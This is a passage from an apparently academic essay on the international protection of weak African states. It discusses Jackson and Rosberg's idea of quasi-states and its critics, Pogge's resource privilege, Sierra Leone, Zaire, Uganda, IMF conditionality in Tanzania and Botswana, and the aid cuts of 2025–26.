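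Including the Congo makes the comparison less flattering to Europe. In 1884 and 1885 the United States and the European powers recognised a new state there under the personal rule of the Belgian king, Leopold II, whose agents then controlled little more than a string of stations along the river. Recognition without capacity therefore predates the 1960s, and in this earlier case it served a European king, who used it to build one of the most brutal colonial regimes in Africa.

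The Congo's army mutinied within a week of independence in 1960. Belgium sent in troops without the Congolese government's consent, and Belgian officers and officials helped Katanga to secede. The secession ended only in January 1963, after United Nations troops had moved against it. Belgium's intervention counts against Jackson and Rosberg's view that non-African powers had been reluctant to intervene uninvited. Belgium had itself been a weak state that stronger outsiders helped to establish in the 1830s, but it used its own strength to help break up the Congo.

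A defender of Jackson could point out that Belgium outgrew its early weakness. It became one of the most industrialised countries in Europe, with a parliament and a working tax system, and part of its army held a corner of the country throughout the First World War. The guarantee of 1839 was also a special bargain rather than a general right that any small nation could claim. Britain did not want France to control the Belgian coast, and none of the powers wanted another to have the country.

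Poland did much worse under the same system. Its neighbours Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to divide it among themselves, and by 1795 they had taken all of its territory. A weak state's survival in eighteenth-century Europe depended largely on its stronger neighbours disagreeing about who should have it. African states after 1960 were better protected, because the rule against annexation covered all of them without a separate bargain for each.

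Grovogui's argument therefore greatly weakens the idea that dependence on other states is peculiar to Africa, but it weakens less the claim that the rules changed after 1945. His example is also mildly encouraging for weak parties, because Belgium used several decades of protection to become strong. But protection did not keep it out of war. Germany, Prussia's successor, invaded in 1914 despite the guarantee Prussia had signed. Britain cited the guarantee as a reason for entering the war, and Belgium recovered its independence because its allies won.

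### Who made these states weak

Another objection is that the word "quasi-state" locates the weakness inside the country and leaves out the people and institutions that caused it. In *Beyond the sovereignty dilemma* (1996), the political theorist Naeem Inayatullah acknowledged that governments use sovereignty to shield their own failings, including the persecution of minorities, but also that it restrains the powerful and lets societies live by their own ideas. He argued that independence is worth little without wealth, which the world economy distributes very unequally. If he is right, a country cannot achieve positive sovereignty through its own efforts alone.

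Branwen Gruffydd Jones (2008), in *The global political economy of social crisis*, made a similar argument about the phrase "failed states", using Somalia as her case. She objected that people who use the phrase treat crises as local in origin and blame culture or bad leaders. In her view, the causes include the social changes made by colonial rule, the kind of state that followed it, the Cold War and global capitalism. She did not deny that many African governments were authoritarian or split into factions, but argued that outside pressures had made these problems worse.

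Somalia's history supports much of this. The colonial powers and Ethiopia divided Somalis among five territories, which gave later Somali governments a reason to claim land from their neighbours. The Soviet Union armed Barre until 1977, and the United States became one of his main supporters a few years later, partly because it wanted to use the port at Berbera. His army was therefore much larger than Somalia's livestock trade could have paid for. Barre used it first against Ethiopia and then against his own cities, and he fell soon after foreign governments cut off aid.

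Growth rates also count against any theory of native incapacity. The Elcano Royal Institute's review reports that many African countries grew nearly as fast as East Asia and Latin America between 1960 and 1980. Bad leadership or local culture can hardly explain why so many of them then got into trouble at about the same time. The debt crisis and the fall in commodity prices explain it much better.

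But outside causes do not explain the differences between countries that faced similar conditions. The actions of leaders and citizens evidently mattered a great deal. Puntland and Somaliland, for example, were much more stable than southern Somalia. Tanzania and Zambia had poor economic records but avoided large-scale political violence, unlike most of their neighbours. Botswana, a landlocked former British protectorate, was very poor at independence but became one of the most successful countries on the continent.

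Accusing Jackson and Rosberg of ignoring colonial rule is also unfair, since they stressed how little capacity the colonies left behind. The criticism applies better to some who borrowed their vocabulary. Rose Parfitt, in *The Unequal Equality of Sovereigns* (2014), connected labels such as "quasi", "juridical" and "failed" to the later doctrine that sovereignty is a responsibility, under which outsiders may legitimately "save" a state they have labelled this way. People who apply these labels therefore help decide which states' protection is open to question.

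A more recent essay from Security in Context, *Sovereignty as Concession*, applies the criticism of the weak-state literature to the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its minerals. It uses an old legal distinction between rule over people and ownership of things to separate formal sovereignty from actual control. A government can remain formally sovereign while signing away much of its control in mining contracts. This doesn't break the rule of non-intervention, because no foreign army has to cross the border. The result is close to the domination that worried Getachew.

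Jackson could still be right about why weak states survived even if these objections are correct, because what makes a state weak may not be what keeps it in existence. The objections cast more doubt on how much survival was worth, since the governments that respect a weak party's borders may also run an economy that keeps it weak.

Jackson returned to failed states in *The Global Covenant* (2000). He defended a society of independent states because it lets peoples with different values coexist without agreeing on how to live. He opposed putting failed states under international trusteeship because he thought independence includes the freedom to make one's own mistakes. He also held that a country's rulers and citizens are mainly responsible for conditions inside it.

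This is a good answer, at least in Jackson's own case, to the fear that talk of quasi-states prepares the way for foreign rule, but it doesn't answer Inayatullah well. People can be held mainly responsible only for conditions they could have changed, and he and Jackson disagreed about how much people could have changed.

### Necessary or sufficient

Jackson and Rosberg can be read as claiming either that recognition was enough to preserve weak African states without any other support, or only that these states would not have survived without it.

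Most of the critics' evidence counts against the first claim. African states had recognition, but also neighbours who shared their fear of secession, local leaders with an interest in keeping the state, and often a foreign patron. Since they usually had all of these at once, their survival cannot show that recognition alone would have been enough.

South Vietnam is a clearer test. Dozens of governments recognised it, but North Vietnam conquered it in 1975, two years after the last American combat troops left, and the two became a single state in 1976. South Vietnam's status was less secure than Zaire's, because North Vietnam claimed to represent the same nation and a Soviet veto had kept the South out of the United Nations. Even so, wide recognition did not save it once no other state was willing to fight for it.

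The second claim is also too strong. Taiwan has lasted for decades without general recognition because it has a capable army and American support, and Northern Cyprus has lasted because Turkish troops protect it. But recognition may well be necessary for a territory that lacks both adequate forces and a dependable patron.

Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that broke away from Azerbaijan in the early 1990s, had a working government for about thirty years. No UN member recognised it as a state, not even Armenia, its protector. In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked, and Armenia did not send its army. The local forces surrendered within a day, more than 100,000 people fled, and the region's government dissolved itself. Several governments condemned the attack but did not ask Azerbaijan to leave, because they had always recognised the land as Azerbaijan's.

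Iraq conquered Kuwait almost as quickly in August 1990, but Kuwait's exiled government could still ask for help as the government of a recognised state, and the Security Council authorised a coalition to restore it. Other states also had strong reasons to fight for Kuwait that had nothing to do with its legal status. Kuwait had a great deal of oil, and neighbouring Saudi Arabia feared that it might be next.

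## How non-intervention protected rulers from their own populations

Sovereign rights belong to the state, but a group of people has to exercise them on its behalf, for example by signing contracts or asking for troops. When Iraq overran Kuwait, the emir and his ministers fled to Saudi Arabia and continued to exercise Kuwait's rights from there to get the country back. Rulers in Zaire, Uganda and Sierra Leone used the same rights to obtain money and soldiers without depending on their populations.

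### Pogge's privileges

Foreign governments, banks and companies need someone to deal with, and they usually accept whoever controls the capital. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2007), in *Severe Poverty as a Human Rights Violation*, compared a gang that robs a warehouse with one that overthrows an elected government. Anyone who buys the warehouse's contents from the first gang has the goods but does not own them. Anyone who buys the country's natural resources from the second gang becomes their owner, and courts and police in every other country will protect the purchase.

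Pogge called this the international resource privilege, the legal power to pass on valid ownership of a country's resources. In the same passage, from the collection *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, he mentioned companies that bought from Mobutu and Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler in the 1990s.

A ruler also has a borrowing privilege, which lets him borrow in the country's name and leaves the country owing the money after he has gone. In his talk *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources*, Pogge (2006) added two more privileges, concerning treaties and arms. A recognised government can buy weapons openly, for example, while its opponents usually have to smuggle them.

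The rule of non-intervention adds to this advantage in a civil war, because only the government may invite foreign forces. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that little would remain of the rule if the opposition could invite them too. The reasoning is sound, but the rule allowed foreign governments to send troops at Mobutu's request while forbidding them to arm the Zaireans who wanted him gone.

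A ruler with these sources of support needs less from the population. A ruler who depends on taxes has to leave people enough to produce something and give them some reason to pay, while one who depends on mines, loans and aid mainly has to hold the capital and the places the money comes from. Englebert contrasts African rulers with those of countries where sovereignty grew out of power at home and long bargaining put limits on legal command.

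The privileges do not make bad government inevitable. Botswana sold diamonds under the same rules as other countries and spent much of the money on roads and schools. But its leaders already faced some limits on their power when the diamond money arrived. Where such limits are missing, the privileges make it easier to govern badly and more rewarding to seize power.

### Sierra Leone's diamonds

Siaka Stevens, who ruled Sierra Leone from 1968 to 1985, had good reason to distrust his army. His party had won the 1967 election, but a coup kept him out of office until other soldiers reversed it the following year. *Political Networks in a Failing State* (Reno, 2003) describes how Stevens then used control of diamond mining, rather than the army, to build his power. He transferred the right to grant mining licences from local chiefs to the Ministry of Mines, which gave licences to his supporters.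 Gangs of illegal miners, who needed his protection, attacked his opponents.

In 1971 plotters got into Stevens's residence, but his bodyguards fought them off. Afterwards he limited the army to 1,500 men. Neighbouring Guinea sent soldiers to protect him.

Reno argues that Stevens and his officials had an interest in weakening their own state, because a rival could have used an efficient army or ministry, built with the diamond money, to replace them. In the late 1950s, officials had complained that colleges were expanding too fast to absorb all the new funding. By the 1980s, civil servants were paid only occasionally. In 1987 the minister of information sold the television transmitter, and two years later the radio tower fell over, which ended state broadcasts outside the capital.

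Unlike the European rulers who had built armies to survive, Stevens had little reason to fear conquest, so he could treat his own army as the main danger.

Diamonds are an awkward example of Pogge's resource privilege, though. Anyone with hand tools can dig diamonds out of Sierra Leone's rivers, and they are easy to smuggle. The Revolutionary United Front, the rebel group that started a civil war in 1991, sold them without any recognition. Part of Stevens's power therefore came from controlling people and places inside the country. His legal title mattered more for the deeper deposits, which required machinery and foreign companies.

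Reno found that these deeper deposits also changed how chiefs behaved. In the upstream district of Kono, chiefs went into business with the president's associates and relied on the government in Freetown to keep them in office. When one of these chiefs shot a critic of the president in 1982, a local official recommended suspending the chief, but the government had the case dropped. Further downstream, chiefs still needed the support of local miners. When the war came, young miners in Kono were more likely to work with the rebels, while the downstream chiefs had more success organising young men to defend their communities. The government's protection had allowed the Kono chiefs to neglect the people around them, which left them exposed when the government could no longer help.

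### Mobutu's loans

Copper gave Mobutu a larger and more dependable income than river diamonds could have. He seized power in 1965 and soon nationalised the Belgian company that mined copper in Katanga. In 1973 he ordered foreigners to hand over their shops, farms and plantations to Zaireans, and most of the valuable ones went to politicians and their relatives. After the copper price collapsed in the mid-1970s, Zaire stopped paying its debts on time.

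In 1978 the International Monetary Fund sent Erwin Blumenthal, a German central banker, to help run Zaire's central bank. He left after about a year, and in 1982 he warned that corruption was so entrenched that the country's creditors had no prospect of getting their money back.

Mobutu visited Washington in 1989. Zaire already owed $9 billion, according to the magazine Third World Resurgence, but the visit still brought it new loans of $187 million from the IMF and $87 million from the World Bank. The magazine reports that by the time Mobutu fled in 1997, the debt had reached $14 billion and his fortune an estimated $5 billion.

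Much of the increase in the debt after 1989 was unpaid interest rather than new lending. Nobody has documented a fortune of $5 billion, and the Swiss authorities found only a few million dollars when they froze his assets. He may have hidden the rest or spent it on palaces and followers, or the estimate may be too high.

The economists Léonce Ndikumana and James Boyce studied the same pattern in 30 countries south of the Sahara. They estimated capital flight, or money that left without appearing in official records, at $187 billion between 1970 and 1996. With interest it came to $274 billion, or 145 percent of what those countries owed. On these figures, people in these countries owned more abroad than their governments had borrowed, but the assets belonged to a few private individuals while the debts were public.

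Ndikumana and Boyce later estimated in *Africa's Odious Debts* that more than half of the money African governments borrowed left again in the same year. Some of it ended up in private accounts at the banks that had made the loans.

These estimates are rough because economists calculate capital flight by subtracting a country's known uses of foreign money from its known receipts, and any error in the records ends up in the total. Some of the money belonged to traders or professionals protecting honest savings from inflation. The timing is consistent with the theft of loans, but it does not prove that the borrowed dollars themselves left the country.

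The consequences for Zaireans are easier to establish. Income per head in 1997 was less than half what it had been at independence. Mobutu looked after his presidential guard but left much of the regular army unpaid, and in September 1991 soldiers looted Kinshasa, the capital. France and Belgium sent troops, mainly to evacuate foreigners. Creditors cancelled about $12 billion of the debt only in 2010, more than a decade after Mobutu's death, and by then many of the people who owed it had been born after he borrowed the money.

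Mobutu stayed in office for several years after the West cut off most of its aid, so foreign money was not all that kept him there. He paid some of his bills by printing the national currency, which is also a right of a recognised government. Inflation reached thousands of percent a year, and the population again bore the cost.

### World Bank aid and offshore accounts

Zaire was an extreme case, so it does not show how much aid rulers usually steal. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, looked for similar diversion of aid in 22 countries that each received World Bank money worth more than 2 percent of GDP a year. For each quarter from 1990 to 2010, they compared the Bank's payments with residents' deposits in foreign banks. They separated deposits in havens known for secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from those in ordinary financial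 centres, such as Germany and France.

When a country received aid worth 1 percent of its GDP, its deposits in havens rose by 3.4 percent in the same quarter, while its deposits in other financial centres did not rise. Since haven deposits averaged 2.2 percent of GDP, the increase was worth about 0.075 percent of GDP, or 7.5 cents for every dollar of aid.

The result held after excluding periods with wars, natural disasters and financial crises, when aid could come in and private money could leave at the same time without any theft. It also held when using only the variation in aid that came from the Bank's earlier commitments. Deposits had not been rising unusually before the payments.

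Andersen and colleagues could not see who owned the accounts. The owners were almost certainly rich, but some might have been contractors paid with aid money for honest work. Leakage was smaller where local contractors did more of the work, which counts against that explanation. It was larger in more corrupt countries and for projects that the World Bank later judged unsatisfactory. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

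The figure also varies a lot with the choice of countries. The leak was about 15 percent in the seven countries most dependent on aid and about 4 percent in a wider group of 46, where the researchers could not rule out zero. The true amounts may be higher, because the data don't include money spent on houses and luxuries or held through shell companies.

These results count against the idea that rulers pocket most aid. An earlier study, which Andersen and colleagues cite, found that 15 percent of oil income leaked in countries with weak political institutions. Donors at least try to check what happens to their money, while a company that buys oil has little reason to. Rulers also gain from aid they don't steal, because if donors pay for clinics, a ruler can spend his own revenue on soldiers.

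### Amin and the neighbour who removed him

Idi Amin, the commander of Uganda's army, overthrew President Milton Obote in January 1971, and Britain recognised his government within two weeks. The next year he expelled most of the country's Asian population. Estimates of how many people his regime killed range from about 80,000 to 500,000.

Jackson and Rosberg gave Uganda in Amin's last years as an example of a government that other states considered legitimate but its own citizens did not. The Organisation of African Unity held its 1975 summit in Kampala, Uganda's capital, and Amin became its chairman for the year. President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania refused to attend. In July 1976 Israeli commandos landed at Entebbe airport to free more than a hundred hostages, whom hijackers were holding there with Amin's help. African governments complained to the UN Security Council that Israel had violated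 Uganda's sovereignty.

Amin then broke the rule that protected him. In the autumn of 1978 his soldiers occupied a strip of northern Tanzania and killed many civilians, and he announced that he had annexed it. The Organisation of African Unity offered to mediate but did not condemn him. Tanzanian forces drove the Ugandans out and, early in 1979, advanced into Uganda with Ugandan exiles. Libya sent troops to help Amin, but Kampala fell in April and he fled.

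Nyerere said there were two separate wars, one in which Tanzania was punishing an aggressor and another in which Ugandans were overthrowing a dictator. He did not claim a right to rescue Ugandans from their government. Self-defence clearly covered the recovery of Tanzanian land, but it is much harder to justify the capture of Kampala that way. Nyerere evidently thought other governments would accept even a strained claim of self-defence more readily than a humanitarian one.

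He was probably right. At the African summit in July 1979, Sudan and Nigeria criticised the invasion. Godfrey Binaisa, Uganda's new president, replied that governments should not hide behind non-interference when a ruler was blatantly violating human rights. Nobody punished Tanzania, and other governments soon dealt with Amin's successors. But Tanzania, one of the poorest countries in the world, had to bear most of the cost of the war, which it estimated at about $500 million. That burden would likely have discouraged other governments from removing a neighbouring ruler like Amin.

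Vietnam got much harsher treatment for a similar act. In January 1979 its army drove the Khmer Rouge, who had killed well over a million Cambodians, from power. That September the UN General Assembly voted by 71 to 35, with 34 abstentions, to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. Vietnam was a Soviet ally and kept its army in Cambodia for ten years, which explains the harsher treatment better than any difference in what the two fallen rulers had done.

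### Sovereign rights against human rights

Jackson's 1990 book has a chapter on this conflict, titled "Sovereign rights versus human rights". A state's sovereign rights protect it from foreign interference, while human rights are supposed to protect people from any abuser, who in a quasi-state is often their own government. But governments write the human rights treaties and are responsible for carrying them out.

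Zaire joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1976. The committee that monitors the treaty found several times in the 1980s that Mobutu's government had violated its opponents' rights, but could not make him act on its findings. African governments adopted their own human rights charter in 1981. The charter required the commission that examined complaints to keep its measures confidential until the heads of state allowed publication.

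Defenders of non-intervention can point out that intervention helped to create some of these rulers. In 1960 Belgium and the United States worked to remove Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first prime minister. The Americans backed Mobutu, then a young colonel, and Belgian officers were present when Katangan soldiers shot Lumumba in January 1961. Mobutu might not have come to power if outsiders had followed the rule of non-intervention more strictly.

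Tanzania's invasion removed Amin but did not give Ugandans a government that protected them. Obote returned to power after a disputed election in 1980, and the civil war that followed may have killed as many people as Amin had. This also weakens the case for removing rulers by force, though it does not show that Tanzania should have left Amin in place, since nobody knows how many more people he would have killed.

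An exception for cruel governments would also require someone to decide which governments are cruel, and strong states are best placed to act on their own answer. In 1938 Hitler justified his demands on Czechoslovakia by alleging that it mistreated its German minority. In 1949 the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's claim that it could sweep mines from Albanian waters without permission, reasoning that a right of intervention would in practice belong to the most powerful states.

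These are good reasons not to let armies cross borders freely, but much weaker reasons to buy a dictator's copper, lend him money or rescue him from rebels. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a people should usually win its freedom by its own efforts, but he made an exception where a foreign power was already helping the other side. By that standard, Mobutu's rescue in Shaba was interference in Zairean politics, even though international law permitted it.

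The privileges Pogge describes could also be restricted without military force. Courts could refuse to recognize buyers as the owners of what a dictator sells them, or refuse to make his successors repay his loans. Someone would still have to decide which rulers lost the privileges, other buyers might step in, and ordinary people might suffer from the lost trade. Lenders later attached conditions to their money, and some governments argued that a state's protection from intervention should depend on how it treats its people.

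Under the rules of the 1970s, protection from foreign intervention belonged to Uganda as a state, and Amin benefited from it until he lost Kampala. It helped spare Ugandans from annexation by Tanzania, but it did not protect them from Amin's police. Ugandans generally had to leave the country to get international protection against their own government. A convention that African governments had adopted in 1969 barred neighbouring states from sending refugees back to a place where their lives were in danger.

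## Aid dependence and the loss of control over policy

Mobutu could borrow in Zaire's name because a recognised government can legally commit its country to a debt. From about 1980, lenders increasingly required policy changes as well as a promise to repay, a practice economists call conditionality. A government that accepted these conditions kept its UN seat, its borders and its legal right to refuse, but it often could no longer set its exchange rate or decide how many teachers to hire on its own.

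### How an adjustment loan worked

The trouble usually began with a shortage of foreign exchange. A government can tax people in the national currency and print more of it, but it needs dollars or another currency accepted abroad to pay for imported fuel, medicines and spare parts. Oil prices more than doubled in 1979 and 1980, and a steep rise in American interest rates made existing debts more expensive. The prices of many commodities that poor countries exported then fell. After Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its debts, commercial banks largely stopped lending to poor countries.

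That left the IMF and the World Bank. An IMF loan started with a letter of intent, in which the government set out what it would do. National officials signed the letter but drafted it with IMF staff. The IMF paid the loan in instalments. Its staff reviewed the government's progress every three or six months, and the next instalment depended on the result.

IMF conditions varied in strictness (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016, *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*). A government had to complete a "prior action" before it got the money. If it missed a "performance criterion", it had to ask the IMF's Executive Board for a waiver, which could damage its reputation with other lenders. A missed "benchmark" was less serious because IMF staff could decide how much it mattered.

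The type of condition also affected how much choice a government had left. Ministers could meet a limit on borrowing by raising taxes or by cutting whatever spending they thought least important, but a structural condition, such as selling the state telephone company, required a particular policy.

The IMF's loan was often fairly small, but losing it could cost a country much larger sums. Creditor governments generally insisted on an IMF programme before they would reschedule debts. Williams (2000) reports in *Aid and sovereignty* that countries without an agreement with the IMF and the World Bank were also very unlikely to get aid from individual governments. By one estimate he cites, the World Bank was the gatekeeper for 75 percent of aid to sub-Saharan Africa.

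### Tanzania's six years without a programme

Tanzania held out for longer than most. The war against Amin had drained its reserves, but in 1979 Nyerere sent home an IMF team that wanted him to devalue the currency. He publicly asked when the IMF had become an international ministry of finance. The two sides agreed on a loan in September 1980, but the government soon exceeded its borrowing limits, and the IMF stopped paying after the first instalment.

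For the next six years Tanzania had no IMF programme. Soap and cooking oil disappeared from the shops, and many factories ran far below capacity because they could not import parts. By the mid-1980s even the Nordic governments, which had been among Nyerere's most sympathetic donors, were urging him to settle. He stepped down as president in 1985, and his successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, reached an agreement with the IMF the following year. The main commitments in Tanzania's recovery programme were to:

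- devalue the shilling, which went from about 17 to the dollar to about 50 within a year
- limit the government's borrowing from banks
- raise interest rates above the rate of inflation
- remove price controls from most goods over several years
- pay farmers more for export crops

Tanzania had more IMF conditions than any other country in 1987 (49) and 1988 (57), by Kentikelenis and colleagues' count. Williams lists it among the countries where aid exceeded a quarter of national income in 1994. Late that year several donors held back money because officials had been excusing importers from taxes. An independent inquiry led by the Canadian economist Gerald Helleiner reported in 1995 that donors had taken over too much of the policymaking.

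Some of the changes were probably good for most Tanzanians. The old exchange rate had made imports cheap for people with permits while penalising farmers who grew export crops, and the economy started growing again after 1986. So a government that loses control over policy does not always end up with worse policy. Nobody had disputed Nyerere's right to refuse the IMF's terms, but Tanzania gave in because it could not afford to keep refusing.

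### 55,465 conditions

Kentikelenis and colleagues searched 4,590 IMF loan documents from 1985 to 2014 and found 55,465 conditions in 131 countries. The median country under a programme had 23 conditions in force in 1985, 47 in 2004 and 44 in 2014. Mauritania was under IMF programmes for 25 of the 30 years and had 1,058 conditions in all.

These totals make the IMF look somewhat more intrusive than it was. The researchers counted a numerical target each time it applied, so a quarterly limit on borrowing could add four conditions a year. About 87 percent of the conditions concerned debt, banking, budgets, taxes, trade and exchange rates, which are mostly the IMF's core business. The rest went further into domestic politics, with 3,303 conditions on state-owned companies and 1,987 on wages, public jobs and pensions. A simple count also gives the sale of a national company the same weight as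 a new tax.

The trend in structural conditions is more informative because they leave a government the least choice. They were rare in the mid-1980s, rose to an average of about 16 per programme in 1998 and 1999, and still averaged about 12 in 2014. Christine Lagarde, the IMF's managing director, was asked about structural adjustment that year and replied, "We don't do that any more."

Structural conditions could shape legislation even in Romania, a European Union member with a much stronger state than Tanzania's. In 2010 Romania's constitutional court struck down pension changes linked to the country's IMF programme, including a 15 percent cut. A few months later the IMF made parliament's approval of pension reform a prior action, and the reform eventually passed over the president's objections. The court and parliament kept all their legal powers, but the government needed the next instalment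 of the IMF loan.

Lenders also enforced some conditions much more firmly than others. From the late 1990s, many programmes set minimum spending on health, education and other social services. Governments in sub-Saharan Africa met only 184 of the 362 minimums for which Kentikelenis and colleagues could find results. The researchers also looked at 18 cases since 2010 in which African governments had missed most or all of these minimums, and in 12 the government had met every budget target on record.

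Social spending minimums were almost always non-binding, so a government could miss them without losing its loan. Governments therefore had a much stronger incentive to meet the budget targets. This does not prove that the budget targets caused the shortfalls in social spending, since some ministers may not have wanted to spend more on clinics.

### Did the conditions weaken governments?

Governments usually borrow from the IMF when they are already in trouble, so a simple comparison with countries that did not borrow would make the IMF seem responsible for problems that existed before the loan.

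Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2019), in *The World System and the Hollowing Out of State Capacity*, tried to address this problem with data on up to 141 developing countries from 1985 to 2014. They measured bureaucratic quality mainly by a risk-rating firm's assessment, which they put on a scale from 0 to 100. They first estimated how likely each country was to enter a programme, partly from whether it had borrowed before and how closely it voted with the large Western powers at the United Nations. After correcting for this, they found that programmes as such had no significant effect on bureaucratic quality.

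They then looked only at countries under programmes, to see whether the type of condition mattered. The IMF might impose more structural conditions on countries with weak bureaucracies, which would make the conditions look harmful even if they were not. The researchers therefore predicted each country's number of structural conditions from its usual number and from how many countries were borrowing at the time. They reasoned that when the IMF has many borrowers, it has less money to spare and demands more conditions to protect repayment, whatever the state of any one country's bureaucracy.

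On this method, each extra structural condition lowered the rating by 1.24 points. Neither numerical targets nor the total number of conditions had a significant effect. The damage accumulates because about 78 percent of a country's rating carries over from one three-year period to the next. A lasting increase of 3.27 structural conditions (one standard deviation) would lower the rating by about 4 points at first and about 18 points in the long run (4.04 / (1 − 0.78)). Conditions requiring privatisation had the largest estimated effects, lowering the rating by up to 8.6 points each. Those on public sector jobs and pay lowered it by up to 4.5 points, possibly because good officials left.

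These numbers are less certain than they look. In the four other versions of the main calculation, the estimate was between about 1.0 and 1.15 points and only weakly significant. The method also works only if surges in IMF lending do not coincide with other troubles in the countries that usually get many structural conditions. That is doubtful for the 1990s, when many former communist countries borrowed while rebuilding their states. But surveys of firms in 43 countries gave a similar result. Each extra structural condition was associated with a rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of firms that reported bribery.

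Research on aid in general is more divided. In 2004 Deborah Bräutigam and Stephen Knack compared African countries over the 1980s and 1990s and found that those with more aid had larger declines in the quality of government and in tax revenue. Much as Eubank did for Somaliland, they argued that governments with foreign money depend less on their taxpayers. They tried to correct for donors sending more money to countries in decline, but it is hard to find anything that affects aid without also affecting how well a country is governed.

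Jones and Tarp (2016), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, found instead that total aid had a small positive effect on political institutions. The effect came mainly from steady flows of "governance aid", which donors give specifically to improve institutions. Their plain-language summary, *Does foreign aid undermine political institutions?*, calls the argument about taxpayers too simple, because the effect depends on the type of aid and how reliably it arrives.

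The two results are compatible to some extent. Bräutigam and Knack studied corruption and administration in Africa during its worst economic decades, while Jones and Tarp studied political institutions in a wider range of countries. Aid could help a country hold better elections while weakening its tax office. This research gives little support to the view that all aid damages government, and somewhat more to a narrower worry about lenders who dictate how a government should be organised.

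### Remaking the state from within

Jackson saw aid as an attempt to make up for the positive sovereignty that quasi-states lacked. Williams argued that this attempt had come to threaten their negative sovereignty. In his account, governments and lenders came to believe that the purpose of sovereignty was to give a people economic development and decent government. When lenders concluded that many African rulers were providing neither, they felt entitled to pursue these goals themselves.

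Aid to sub-Saharan Africa rose from 3.4 percent of the region's income in 1980 to 16.3 percent in 1994, partly because of the region's economic decline. By 1990, donors were paying 85 percent of Malawi's health budget.

The World Bank began as an adviser that let governments choose their own projects, and its founding rules barred it from interfering in politics. By the 1990s it was largely choosing and preparing the projects itself. Williams describes one in Ghana that was meant to help local councils collect property tax. The Bank's plans covered street names, the scale and contour lines of maps, and training for officials in subjects from bookkeeping to the role of a local councillor. The aim was for the Ghanaian state to eventually manage without such help. In Jackson's terms, the Bank was building positive sovereignty by taking over decisions that negative sovereignty was supposed to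 protect from outside interference.

Leiteritz (2001), in *Sovereignty, developing countries and international financial institutions*, disputed the causes Williams gave for this change. Ideas about the purpose of sovereignty are hard to separate from bargaining power. Lenders may have changed their view of African governments in the 1980s, but those governments also became much more desperate for money.

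A more basic objection is that the governments consented. Ministers signed a letter for every project, and states give up some freedom in return for benefits whenever they sign a treaty. Williams thought this argument was naive about the relationship between a poor country and its lenders. It is still strong in law, because refusing to lend is not an intervention, just as the American aid cuts in Nicaragua's case were not. Consent is a weaker moral defence when the alternative is running out of fuel and medicine, and weaker still when the ministers who sign are not accountable to the people affected.

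Governments also evaded many of the conditions they had accepted. Williams acknowledged that they delayed, bargained and played donors off against each other, which was easier in countries with 25 or 30 official aid agencies. The economist Paul Collier noted that Kenya had promised the World Bank the same farm reform four times in fifteen years, each time in return for aid. In 2001 the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle argued that many African governments had carried out only part of what they promised, and that aid helped rulers put off changes that would have hurt their supporters.

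This counts against the idea that lenders ran these countries. But evasion mostly protects whatever a ruler most wants to keep, which may be jobs for his followers or a share of the aid. It doesn't let a government openly adopt and carry out a policy that lenders oppose. Ordinary people could therefore miss out on both helpful policies that lenders blocked and helpful reforms that their rulers blocked.

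From the late 1990s donors talked more about "ownership", meaning that governments should believe in their own reforms. *‘Ownership’, Sovereignty and Global Governance* (Williams, 2006) describes this as a move away from conditionality as the main way of dealing with recipient states. IMF loans still carried structural conditions, which suggests that the move was limited.

In *The Politics of Aid* (2009), the political scientist Lindsay Whitfield and her colleagues compared how eight African governments dealt with donors. Ghana, Mali, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia had fairly little control over their policies. Ethiopia and Rwanda had much more, although both received a lot of aid. Their governments were disciplined and had clear plans, and donors valued them as allies or success stories. But both governments also repressed their opponents, so their greater control over policy did not extend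 to the population.

### Botswana

Botswana's government had the most control over policy in Whitfield's comparison, even though Britain was paying about half of its ordinary expenses at independence in 1966. Its officials wrote a national plan and asked donors to pay for parts of it. They turned down projects that the government could not staff or afford after the donor left.

Geologists found diamonds the year after independence, and the income soon made the country much less dependent on aid. The government saved part of this income as foreign reserves. When diamond sales slumped in the early 1980s, it devalued the currency, held down wages and cut spending, much as the IMF would probably have demanded. But it made these decisions itself, could pay for imports from its savings, and never needed an IMF adjustment programme.

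Botswana's success is hard to copy because it had fewer than a million people and very rich mines. Careful planning would have achieved much less without these advantages. But Sierra Leone also had diamonds, and Stevens used them to weaken his own administration. Botswana kept control of its policy because it had both an independent income and officials able to plan how to use it, which is close to what Jackson meant by positive sovereignty.

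### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, President Trump froze most American foreign aid for a review. By March his administration had cancelled 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, which closed in July. Britain announced it would cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. France and Germany also cut theirs.

Health services were especially exposed to the cuts because donors often paid for staff and medicines as well as buildings. In the spring of 2025, the World Health Organization surveyed its offices in 108 countries, and about 70 percent reported disruption to health services. In Mozambique the cuts affected more than 30,000 health workers, according to the UN's AIDS agency. Malawi still relied on donors for more than half of its health spending. A study in *The Lancet* projected that the American cuts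 could cause 14 million more deaths by 2030, but that figure depends heavily on assumptions about how much of the lost funding other donors and the countries themselves would replace.

Some governments replaced part of the money. Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the health budget, and Ghana released more of its health insurance tax for health services. Poorer countries were much less able to do this. Even Botswana was affected, since the United States had helped pay for its HIV programme and diamond sales had slumped again. In August 2025 its president declared a public health emergency because hospitals were running out of medicines.

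Recipients had not caused the cuts by breaking the conditions of their aid. A government that had met every target could still lose its clinics because of an election abroad. The rule of non-intervention gave no protection, because it does not oblige other states to keep funding aid.

The United States then offered individual governments new health agreements, whose terms revived the old argument about consent. Kenya signed the first in December 2025. It was to receive $1.6 billion over five years and promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Within days, a Kenyan court suspended the parts that involved sharing health data. Zimbabwe withdrew from talks on a similar agreement worth $367 million, objecting that the terms on data would undermine its sovereignty. In February 2026, American officials said they would start winding down health aid to Zimbabwe.

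## Protection that depends on good government

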